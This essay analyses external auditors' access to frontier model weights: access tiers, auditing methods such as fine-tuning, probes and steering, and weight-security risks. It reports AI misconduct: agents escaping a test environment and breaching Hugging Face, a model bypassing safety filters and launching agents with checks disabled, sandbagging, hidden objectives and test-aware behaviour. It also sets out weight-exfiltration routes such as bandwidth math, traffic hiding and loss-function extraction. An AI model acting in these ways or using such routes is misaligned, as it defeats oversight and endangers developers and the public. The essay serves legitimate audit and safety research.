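# Can External Auditors Be Given Compelled Access to Frontier Model Weights?

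## Model weights, external auditors and levels of access

Model weights are the numbers an AI developer sets through training. Together with the model's code, they determine how the model behaves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day, on servers they control, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. External auditors are people or organizations outside the developer who check a model, or the developer's claims about it, and report to others. Most of them use a similar connection, on terms the developer sets, and many want deeper access. Developers resist because deeper access could expose trade secrets and personal data, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out. Under compelled access, a law, regulator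 or court would require the developer to provide access, with a penalty for refusal.

### What weights are and why nobody can recall a copy

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The simplest kind of layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where x is the input list, W and b are the layer's weights, f is a simple fixed function and h is the output list. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Frontier models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, according to *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden tampering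 with models.

Three more terms recur in discussions of audits. Activations are the intermediate numbers (the h above) that the layers produce for one input, so they change with every prompt while the weights stay fixed. A gradient gives, for each weight, how much a small change would raise or lower a chosen measure, such as the model's error on a task. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour.

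An auditor learns almost nothing from reading the weights as a list, because a person cannot look up what a single weight means. Auditors learn by running the model, watching its activations, and making changes to see what happens. This requires being able to compute on the weights, but not always having a copy of them.

Anyone with a copy of the weights, the code and enough suitable chips can run the model and make further copies. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A developer can cancel an auditor's login, log its queries and repair a fault in a model on its own servers, but it can do none of this to files on someone else's machine. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the filters that screen prompts and answers are usually separate programs, so a thief can use stolen weights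 without them. If the developer has trained the model itself to refuse harmful requests, whoever holds the weights can try to train the refusals away.

Some companies publish their models' weights. Outsiders can inspect these open-weight models in ways that a closed release does not allow, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. Because they don't need a court order to do this, compelled access is an issue only for models whose weights the developer keeps private.

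### From queries to a copy

The shallowest form of access is black-box access, in which the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs as a customer would, with all safeguards on. If the model declines to explain how to make a pathogen, the auditor cannot tell whether the model lacks the information or a filter blocked the answer.

A developer can remove much of that ambiguity without showing any internals. It can switch off the filters, supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse, and reveal the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It can also let the auditor query checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights saved during training. OpenAI says in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Developers let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, use their most capable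 internal models with the raw chains of thought for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. All of this still counts as black-box access, which Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 is not enough for a rigorous audit.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. The auditor might see token probabilities or some activations, or might fine-tune the model on the auditor's own data through an interface that the developer runs.

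White-box access lets the auditor inspect and compute on all of a model's internals. The auditor can read and change activations, calculate gradients, and fine-tune the model with a loss function (the formula that scores errors during training) of their own design. With hosted weight access, the auditor does this by running code on machines that the developer or a trusted host controls, and receives the results. The parties set technical and contractual limits on this work, and researchers call access under such limits structured access.

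At the highest level of access, the auditor receives a copy of the weights. Only this level lets the auditor work without the developer watching and repeat a test on the identical model years later, even if the developer no longer offers that model.

The term "white-box access" can refer to either of these last two arrangements. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, defines it as possession of the weights, the training data and the pipeline that produced the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define it by what the evaluator can do, and note that the weights can stay on the developer's servers throughout. A law or order that granted "white-box access" without defining it would leave open the most sensitive point, which is whether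 the developer has to hand over any files.

The access an auditor needs depends on what it is trying to find out. Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors with small neural networks and varied how much of the target model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had. Extra queries and computing power helped more than seeing the model's internals when the auditor had to measure how differently a model treated two groups of people. But when it had to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another, an auditor that saw only the final yes-or-no output did no better than chance, however many queries it made. The target models in both experiments were tiny, with five inputs each, so the figures do not carry over to frontier models. The reasoning behind the contrast probably does, because an auditor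 can measure a gap between average outputs from the outputs alone but cannot detect a well-chosen false answer that way.

### Information that is not in the weights

The weight files do not record what the developer left out of the training data, which monitors run on the model in use, or who approved its release. Charnock and colleagues sort the non-public information an evaluator might need into four groups: training data, the settings of the deployed system, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues also include staff interviews, decision logs and records of how the company used its computing power. They worry that an audit can assess one model correctly but still misjudge the company, for example when the flagship product is well controlled and a riskier internal model goes unexamined. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful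 external testing* (2026) similarly argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, often long before release.

### Two scales of access

Two proposals from January 2026 group these elements into levels of access. Charnock and colleagues wrote theirs to specify what counts as "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for but does not define. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels, each adding to the one before.

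Access Level 1 consists of black-box access with the extras described above (checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought, and a switch for the filters) and basic information. That information includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the topics excluded from training, statements about internal test results, and a description of the safeguards and how well they perform. The evaluator gets at least 20 business days.

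Access Level 2 also lets evaluators fine-tune the model on data they choose, control how it samples tokens, and see token probabilities and the filters' results for each prompt. The developer also describes its own test methods in detail. The minimum time stays the same.

Access Level 3 is white-box. The evaluator can see full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tune the model with its own loss function, and access the filters directly. The developer provides a detailed breakdown of the training data, complete internal test reports with transcripts, and its rules on which employees can access which systems. The evaluator gets more than 20 business days for the evaluation.

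Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that the Code allows others. They considered Level 2 clearly feasible for developers. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had yet piloted Level 3's white-box access on a closed model. Some evaluations fell short of even Level 1. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

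Brundage and colleagues first define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence a sceptical reader can place in an audit's conclusions. They then use the level to determine how much access auditors need.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with chain of thought, logits and a switch for the filters; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says about itself |
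| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; computing records; the company's full safety arguments; interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
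| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of weights, training data and deployment settings; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; several audit teams; short-notice visits | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks |

They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if heavy investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year at the highest level.

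No level on either scale has the auditor take away the weight files. The deepest access these specialists ask for is access to weights in place, which is easier to defend than a demand to hand them over. But the upper AALs require concessions that a developer will not readily make. At AAL-3, the auditor may look wherever it likes and is paid by someone other than the company it audits. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues write, government involvement is probably necessary.

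Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) proposes a simpler standard, under which outside evaluators should get the functional equivalent of whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators do not need it. The rule would not need updating as the technology changes, but applying it would require an outsider to know what access the internal testers had.

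### Who counts as an auditor

Auditors can have very different legal positions. A regulator is a public body with its own powers, and it may have to keep much of what it learns confidential. It can also appoint an outside expert, such as a laboratory or an academic, who works under its authority and answers its questions.

Other auditors get access because the developer hires or invites them, and a contract sets what they can see. They include the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in the autumn of 2026. These are outsiders who work inside the company with some of the permissions its employees have. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see and no settled system for funding them.

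Independent researchers have neither a mandate nor a contract. They usually send black-box queries to the public product, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes, and sometimes catch behaviour in everyday use that controlled tests miss.

A power given to one of these groups does not extend to the others. If a statute lets a regulator demand the weights, the regulator's staff can examine them, but a university researcher who suspects a fault can still use only the public interface, and a hired auditor still has only the access its contract allows.

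### Four routes and three tests

Auditors could gain access in four ways. A developer and an auditor can sign an agreement that sets the terms of access. Under the essential facilities doctrine in competition law, a court or authority may order a dominant company to share something its rivals cannot do without. A judge may order a developer to open its systems to the other side's experts in a lawsuit, or to a monitor who checks that the company obeys a ruling. A legislature can pass a law that lets a regulator demand access or requires developers to admit auditors, with a penalty for refusal.

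Three questions let us compare these routes, and a recent case shows how they work. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation that followed.

In that case, three researchers had access, at OpenAI's offices. A description of any access route should name the group that gets access, since "external auditors" could mean a regulator's staff or anyone with a research question.

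What auditors can do once inside depends on their level of access, the time they have, the supporting records they receive and their right to publish. Generous terms on one of these can hide poor terms on another. The researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

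A developer that refuses access under an agreement may face nothing worse than a bad report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without good reason, as financial auditors do. A statute can punish refusal with a fine or a ban from the market. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not even require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, because its reporting duty covers only a narrow class of events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk.

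## What auditors can learn from the weights that queries do not show

Casper, Ezell and colleagues gave the argument for allowing auditors more than queries its current form in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They observed that every publicly known outside audit of a leading model had relied on queries, with at most a few documents from the developer. They argued that queries can reveal a fault but cannot establish that a model has none. An auditor who can compute on the weights can also use gradient-guided attacks, interpretability (the study of what a model's internals represent) and fine-tuning. Later tests of parts of this argument favour fine-tuning most clearly, while interpretability tools have often done no better than well-designed queries.

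### What 1,000 clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 prompts independently and at random from users' requests, sends them to a model and sees no failures. If the model fails on a share p of such requests, the probability of 1,000 clean results is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%. For n clean tests, the bound is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

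A failure rate of 0.3% can still be high. A service that answers a million such requests a day could fail 3,000 times a day without contradicting the auditor's result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rarer faults, which the company found by monitoring its own use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, or launched helper agents with the checks switched off. At a rate of 0.01%, 1,000 test prompts have less than a one-in-ten chance of producing a single case. More prompts would solve this problem, since 30,000 tests without a failure bring the bound down to 0.01%.

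They would not help with a fault that depends on a trigger. Suppose someone has trained a model to write insecure code whenever a particular 20-character string appears in the request. None of the auditor's prompts contains the string, so no test reveals the fault. The 0.3% bound is still correct as an average over ordinary requests, almost none of which contain the string, but the auditor can infer nothing from it about requests that do. Anyone who knows the string can set off the fault every time. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system.

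The bound also does not apply to real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The calculation assumes that tests and real requests come from the same population. If they do not, the failure rate in tests, p_test, can differ from the failure rate in real use, p_use, and 1,000 tests without a failure limit only p_test. A model that fails on 10% of real requests, but never on requests that look like tests, will pass any number of recognisable tests.

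### What the three techniques add

A gradient-based attack is an automated search for an input that makes the model fail. With an image classifier, the attacker computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, changes the pixels to increase that error, and repeats. Text is harder to attack because a token cannot change by a small amount. Attackers can instead use the gradient to pick promising token swaps, try them, and keep those that bring the model closer to a forbidden answer. The result is often gibberish that no human tester would think to type. An auditor can also attack the model's internal activations instead of the prompt. If the model still behaves well when the auditor pushes its activations directly towards failure, that is some evidence about triggers that nobody has found.

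Auditors who can only send queries can get part of this advantage by computing an attack on an open-weight model and trying the resulting string on the closed one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way, and that people writing prompts by hand also did well. Searching with gradients is faster and finds different kinds of failure, but finding no failures still doesn't prove that the model has none.

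Interpretability could come closer to such proof. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. With queries, the auditor can compare the answers that self-described conservatives and liberals receive, one topic at a time. With activations, the auditor can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to predict the user's politics. If the probe fails, the model has probably not kept that information and so cannot act on it on any topic. But a probe may also fail because the model stores the information in a form too complex for it to detect, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

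Fine-tuning tests what a model could do, as opposed to what it normally does. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training may hide an ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid such safety training. An auditor who fine-tunes a model on such examples learns what a thief, or a customer with fine-tuning rights, could get out of it. Queries to the ordinary model cannot show this. If the auditor queries a helpful-only version instead, they have to trust that the developer brought out everything the model can do.

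### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers compare auditing methods by planting a fault in a model and asking people who do not know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the aim of exploiting flaws in the system that graded it, and trained it to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found it. Four teams and one model are too few to show how much any level of access contributed, and the same people cannot repeat the test because they now know the answer.

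Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) reported a harder contest that December in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which of five models were sandbagging. A red team had trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

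In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could send prompts, read transcripts and run probes on activations, but could not train the models or use gradients. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three benign models. Queries failed because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, which made their mistakes look natural. Probes did better and detected deception in one sandbagger, but the benign models' odd behavior also triggered them.

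In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 worked answers from a stronger model. Training on a single correct answer restored both sandbaggers to full performance, including the one the team had missed. Even so, the team classified only two of the five models correctly. Training sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging.

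Elicitation by fine-tuning therefore worked much better than detection, and for many audits elicitation is enough. An auditor who needs to know whether a model can help make a weapon can fine-tune it and measure what it does, without deciding whether it was hiding the ability. However, the auditor needs at least one correct answer to the kind of question at issue, because examples from other tests did not work. A password that researchers planted may also be easier to overcome than a tendency that arose on its own during training.

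AuditBench, a much larger comparison, gives less support to white-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They combined two methods of planting each behaviour with two of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than a human auditor, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

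With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as raw text, outside its usual chat format. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also used only the model's inputs and outputs.

White-box tools helped auditing in some conditions and hurt it in others. They helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the auditing agent did slightly worse with the tools than without them. One tool that steered the target model towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The target often admitted to faults it did not have, which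 sent the agent after false leads.

One planted behaviour, criticising specific laws on AI, shows both the value and the limits of these tools. Using the chat interface, the agent found it in only 1 of 16 attempts. The agent succeeded 8 times with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can name, and 15 times with either of two black-box tools.

AuditBench is good evidence that looking inside a model is not necessarily better than questioning it cleverly. But it covers only part of Casper and colleagues' case, because the agent could not fine-tune the targets or attack them with gradients. The agent also failed to follow up evidence that a human expert might have pursued. On a model that cheated on code tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions. Even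 the best black-box tools need more than a customer's chat window, because the auditor has to control the raw text that the model continues, and a developer can withhold that control.

### Models that recognise tests

Much of the recent case for deeper access concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research's web page *A Science of Scheming* reports a three-day test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41–51% of samples Astra stated that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment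 at all for this reason.

Auditors can use queries to measure some of the effect that test awareness has on a model's behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which the model took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). The result is tentative because it rests on a couple of days' work and a single environment. The method is also limited because an auditor can tell a model that it is in a test, but cannot easily convince a suspicious model that it is not.

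Doing that requires control over the model's reasoning or its activations. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. But written reasoning can be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that late in one training process, a model's reasoning about its situation had in some scenarios become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in a test.

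The alternative is to alter the activations, a technique called steering, which only someone with write access to them can use. Heidari and colleagues reused 16 pairs of prompts from Tian Tian Hua and colleagues' *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. If a(x) is the model's activation at some layer for prompt x, the direction v is the average of a(real) − a(test) over the pairs. During generation, the researchers replace each activation h at that layer with h + αv. A positive α pushes the model towards treating the situation as real, and a negative α towards treating it as a test. According to Apollo, Anthropic suppressed internal representations of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase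 in certain forms of misaligned behaviour.

Activations can also reveal awareness of being tested that a model does not state. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5% and spoken awareness at 0.8%. Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap in six open-weight models. At the best layer of every model, their probe distinguished benchmark prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that it ranked a random pair of prompts, one of each kind, in the right order more than 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness.

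These measurements are still crude. In four of the six models, the probe's score for a prompt predicted whether the model would mention a test no better than a random direction did. Strong steering made one model return empty answers. Benchmark questions also look different from ordinary chats, so a probe might be detecting the format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that much of the apparent awareness in models' answers comes from format, but that there is also a real internal signal. Rewording the prompts cut one model's accuracy at distinguishing between tests and real use from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe on its activations still scored at least 0.98.

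Developers already run such analyses on their own models, but outsiders see only what they publish. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's white-box review of Mythos 5.2. By the review's measure, test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic said almost nothing about how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic had reported only modest effects on behaviour for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5. An outside auditor could measure the effect for Mythos 5.2, but only if it could steer the model.

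### Faults that arise before the model is finished

Auditors usually apply these techniques to a finished model, shortly before release. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that this is too late, because by then a model in internal use might already have tried to corrupt the training of its successor. It cited the breach of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which arose so early in development that tests of a final version could not have caught it. Apollo also argued that a finished model may recognise the test, and that some risks depend on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which no test of the model can measure.

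Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains why a model's final weights may contain less evidence of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, than earlier weights do. A scheming model escapes detection at the end of training only if it avoids visible misbehaviour while its developers have effective oversight and its reasoning is too obscure to predict its behaviour in other circumstances. Partway through training, one of these conditions may not yet hold, so the scheming may be easier to detect. A developer might then notice alarming passages in the model's reasoning, train it on more wholesome examples, and repeat this whenever more appear. Each step is reasonable, but after enough of them the reasoning may look clean whether or not the model still tends to scheme. An auditor with complete access to the final weights would not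 know how often the developer had done this.

Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine checkpoints, the training data and tasks, and a log of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded. Auditors can test checkpoints with queries if they can see the raw reasoning. The data and the log are company information. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) adds the model's record in internal use, because a developer should be able to show that no model tried to subvert its controls there. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a trial of this approach at OpenAI.

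The part of the argument about scheming rests on the conjecture that scheming is easier to detect during training, which Apollo is very uncertain about. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments, so there is no real case to test a method on. Apollo also has an interest in the answer, because it intends to carry out such assessments itself. But auditors need the company's records of training and internal use whether or not any model schemes. Developers also acknowledge the weakness of late tests. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviours before release remains challenging.

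METR's assessments of Anthropic's models show how much an evaluator may depend on company information. In June 2026 METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It needed harder tasks, which access to the weights would not have supplied. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and supplemented these with ten working days of queries. In November METR published a summary on Mythos 5.2 based on queries and some company information, and referred readers who wanted a broader view to a separate assessment based on much more internal material. An evaluator can use company information to answer questions that tests cannot, but has to trust the company's figures if it cannot inspect the underlying records.

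### Which questions need the weights

Auditors can answer many questions without weights or company records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit because queries capture how a system behaves in practice, the same method works on any model, and this access carries less risk than deeper kinds. An auditor who wants to know how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice should start with queries, and may not need to go further. However, queries are weaker evidence of how a model behaves in practice when it can distinguish tests from real use.

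| Audit question | What the auditor needs | Main limit on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model fail on ordinary requests? | Queries | Rare failures need very many prompts |
| What could someone get from the model by retraining it? | Fine-tuning | The auditor needs good examples of the task |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Fine-tuning, with probes as a secondary clue | Benign models may improve as well |
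| Does its good behaviour depend on recognising tests? | Edits to its reasoning or activations | Strong steering can damage the model |
| Could an unknown trigger set off a fault? | Gradients and activations | No current method can rule it out |
| Did training reward deception, and how did the developer respond to warnings? | Checkpoints, training data and decision logs | The records must be complete |
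| Do the company's controls work during internal use? | Monitoring records and staff interviews | The auditor may see only a sample |

The case for full white-box access is strongest for the questions about test awareness and hidden triggers. Grey-box access is enough for fine-tuning. None of these techniques requires a copy of the weights, and Casper and colleagues themselves suggested that auditors run white-box methods on the developer's servers. An order to hand over the final weights would expose the developer's most valuable asset without showing the auditor how the model had been trained or what it had done inside the company.

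## How weights could leak through auditors and how to prevent it

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the developer's whole training effort and needs little more than chips to use it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND that draws on interviews with about 30 specialists, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating a thousand tokens with a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

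A rival company could use a stolen copy of the weights to sell a competing service. A criminal could run the model without its filters and refusals. A government could do both and keep the theft secret, since, according to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone finds them.

Each additional holder of the weights makes a leak more likely. If each holder has an independent 1% chance of losing its copy each year, the yearly chance of a leak is 1% with one holder and about 10% (1 − 0.99^10) with ten. The true risk may grow faster, because an attacker can target the holder with the worst security. RAND knew of at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both leaked through outsiders who had received them legitimately, approved researchers in Meta's case and an early customer in Mistral's.

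### Attack routes and security levels

RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights and found real-world uses of most of them. Many need no clever code, such as bribing or blackmailing an employee, getting an accomplice hired, stealing a login, breaking into a supplier, or misusing access that the company approved. The specialists RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. An auditor with hosted access to the weights has some of an insider's opportunities to steal them, and giving an auditor a copy adds another organization that attackers could break into.

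RAND then defined five security levels (SLs), each meant to withstand more capable attackers than the one below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Controls that matter most for an audit |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, and a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, with every copy monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software interfaces that make copying hard, or an isolated room |
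| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output; no third-party access to the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network or in special tamper-proof devices |

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. There is little public evidence of where developers stand in 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework from weights to research secrets. On current practice, RAND wrote only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, which does not show that any of them could keep out a leading state.

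Taken literally, RAND's SL4 benchmark would limit auditors to querying the model, because it never gives third parties access to the weights or the protected machines around them. This resembles an older industry position. VentureBeat quoted OpenAI as saying that it gave third parties access through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, so that the weights and source code "remain controlled". A developer could cite the benchmark as expert support for resisting an access order. But RAND offered its benchmarks as guidance, not as a standard, and a law could treat vetted auditors the same way as staff who meet the same conditions.

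### Copying times and outbound limits

A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. The time needed to copy it is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. At 1 GB per second, copying takes about 17 minutes. At 100 kB per second, it takes about 116 days, which gives a security team time to notice.

But a thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND says models still perform decently at four bits per weight, which halves the files in this example. Many models also consist of "experts", sub-networks that are not all used at once, and stealing only some of them might be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size. It also gives 400 kB per hour as an example of a much stricter limit.

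| Outbound limit | Full model (1 TB) | Four-bit version (500 GB) | A tenth of the size (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB per second | 17 minutes | 8 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 100 kB per second | 116 days | 58 days | 12 days |
| 400 kB per hour | 285 years | 143 years | 29 years |

At 100 kB per second, a thief who needs only a tenth of the data could finish within the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues propose for an ordinary evaluation. The limit also has to apply to all users combined. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might get a quota of 1 GB a month, with at most 50 accounts. If a thief controlled all 50 accounts, they could take 600 GB in a year, which is more than the four-bit version of this model.

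Some of RAND's specialists considered limits on how fast data can leave extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. For white-box audits, the effect of a limit depends largely on where the analysis happens. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer, at two bytes each, produces 2 MB of activations per token. A 1,000-token conversation produces 2 GB, which would take about seven months to export at 400 kB per hour. But if the auditor trains a probe on those activations next to the model, the probe for one layer is a list of 10,000 numbers, which takes up 20 kB and can be exported in three minutes.

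Limiting what customers receive is harder. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic has adopted upload limits, but they estimate that inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, now produce around 1 TB of tokens a day. An attacker who controlled these servers could hide pieces of the weights in that traffic. Rinberg and colleagues propose giving a checker the random seed used to choose each token, so that it can spot tokens the model was very unlikely to have produced. An auditor's connection carries far less text than the public service, so a developer can cap it tightly without affecting customers.

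Outbound limits don't stop an employee who has permission to make copies, or a person who walks out with a drive. They also don't prevent someone from misusing the model in place. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who asks a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. They add that an evaluator can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the token probabilities the model returns.

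A limit also does not protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some of these can be conveyed in a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Their main remedy is compartmentalization, under which people see only what their work requires. This conflicts with the purpose of a broad audit, because the training records and decision logs that an auditor often most needs to judge a company are also likely to contain its research secrets. An auditor may therefore pose a greater risk to these secrets than to the weights.

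### What each safeguard leaves of the audit

Charnock and colleagues, building on Casper and colleagues, argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards can probably reduce the risks enough to allow deeper access. Each safeguard also affects what an auditor can do.

An isolated room gives the auditor the most freedom. In RAND's version, people can run any code on the weights and see unlimited output, but the computers have no network connection and nobody may bring electronic devices in or out. All the techniques of Access Level 3 still work, including gradients, steering and custom loss functions. However, the auditor can't use online tools, get help from colleagues elsewhere or run tests in which an AI agent needs the internet, and must return to the room to repeat an experiment. RAND calls the approach promising but expensive and hard to scale. OpenAI's secure on-site environment,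 covered in the next section, is one version.

Developers can instead lend auditors company laptops and accounts. The accounts can expire automatically and give access only to the systems that the audit requires. In principle, the auditor can then use any technique that employees with the same permissions can. But the developer can see the auditor's test questions and could train a later model on them. The auditor may also be unable to use familiar tools. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular interpretability software, give the user full access to the weights and so do not meet SL3.

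A stricter option is a software interface limited to a short list of functions that the developer's security team has approved. Auditors can still query the model, see token probabilities and fine-tune it on their own data. RAND warns against letting users run arbitrary loss functions and see the results, because an engineer could easily extract the weights that way. For example, they could define a loss equal to a single weight, read the result and repeat for the other weights.

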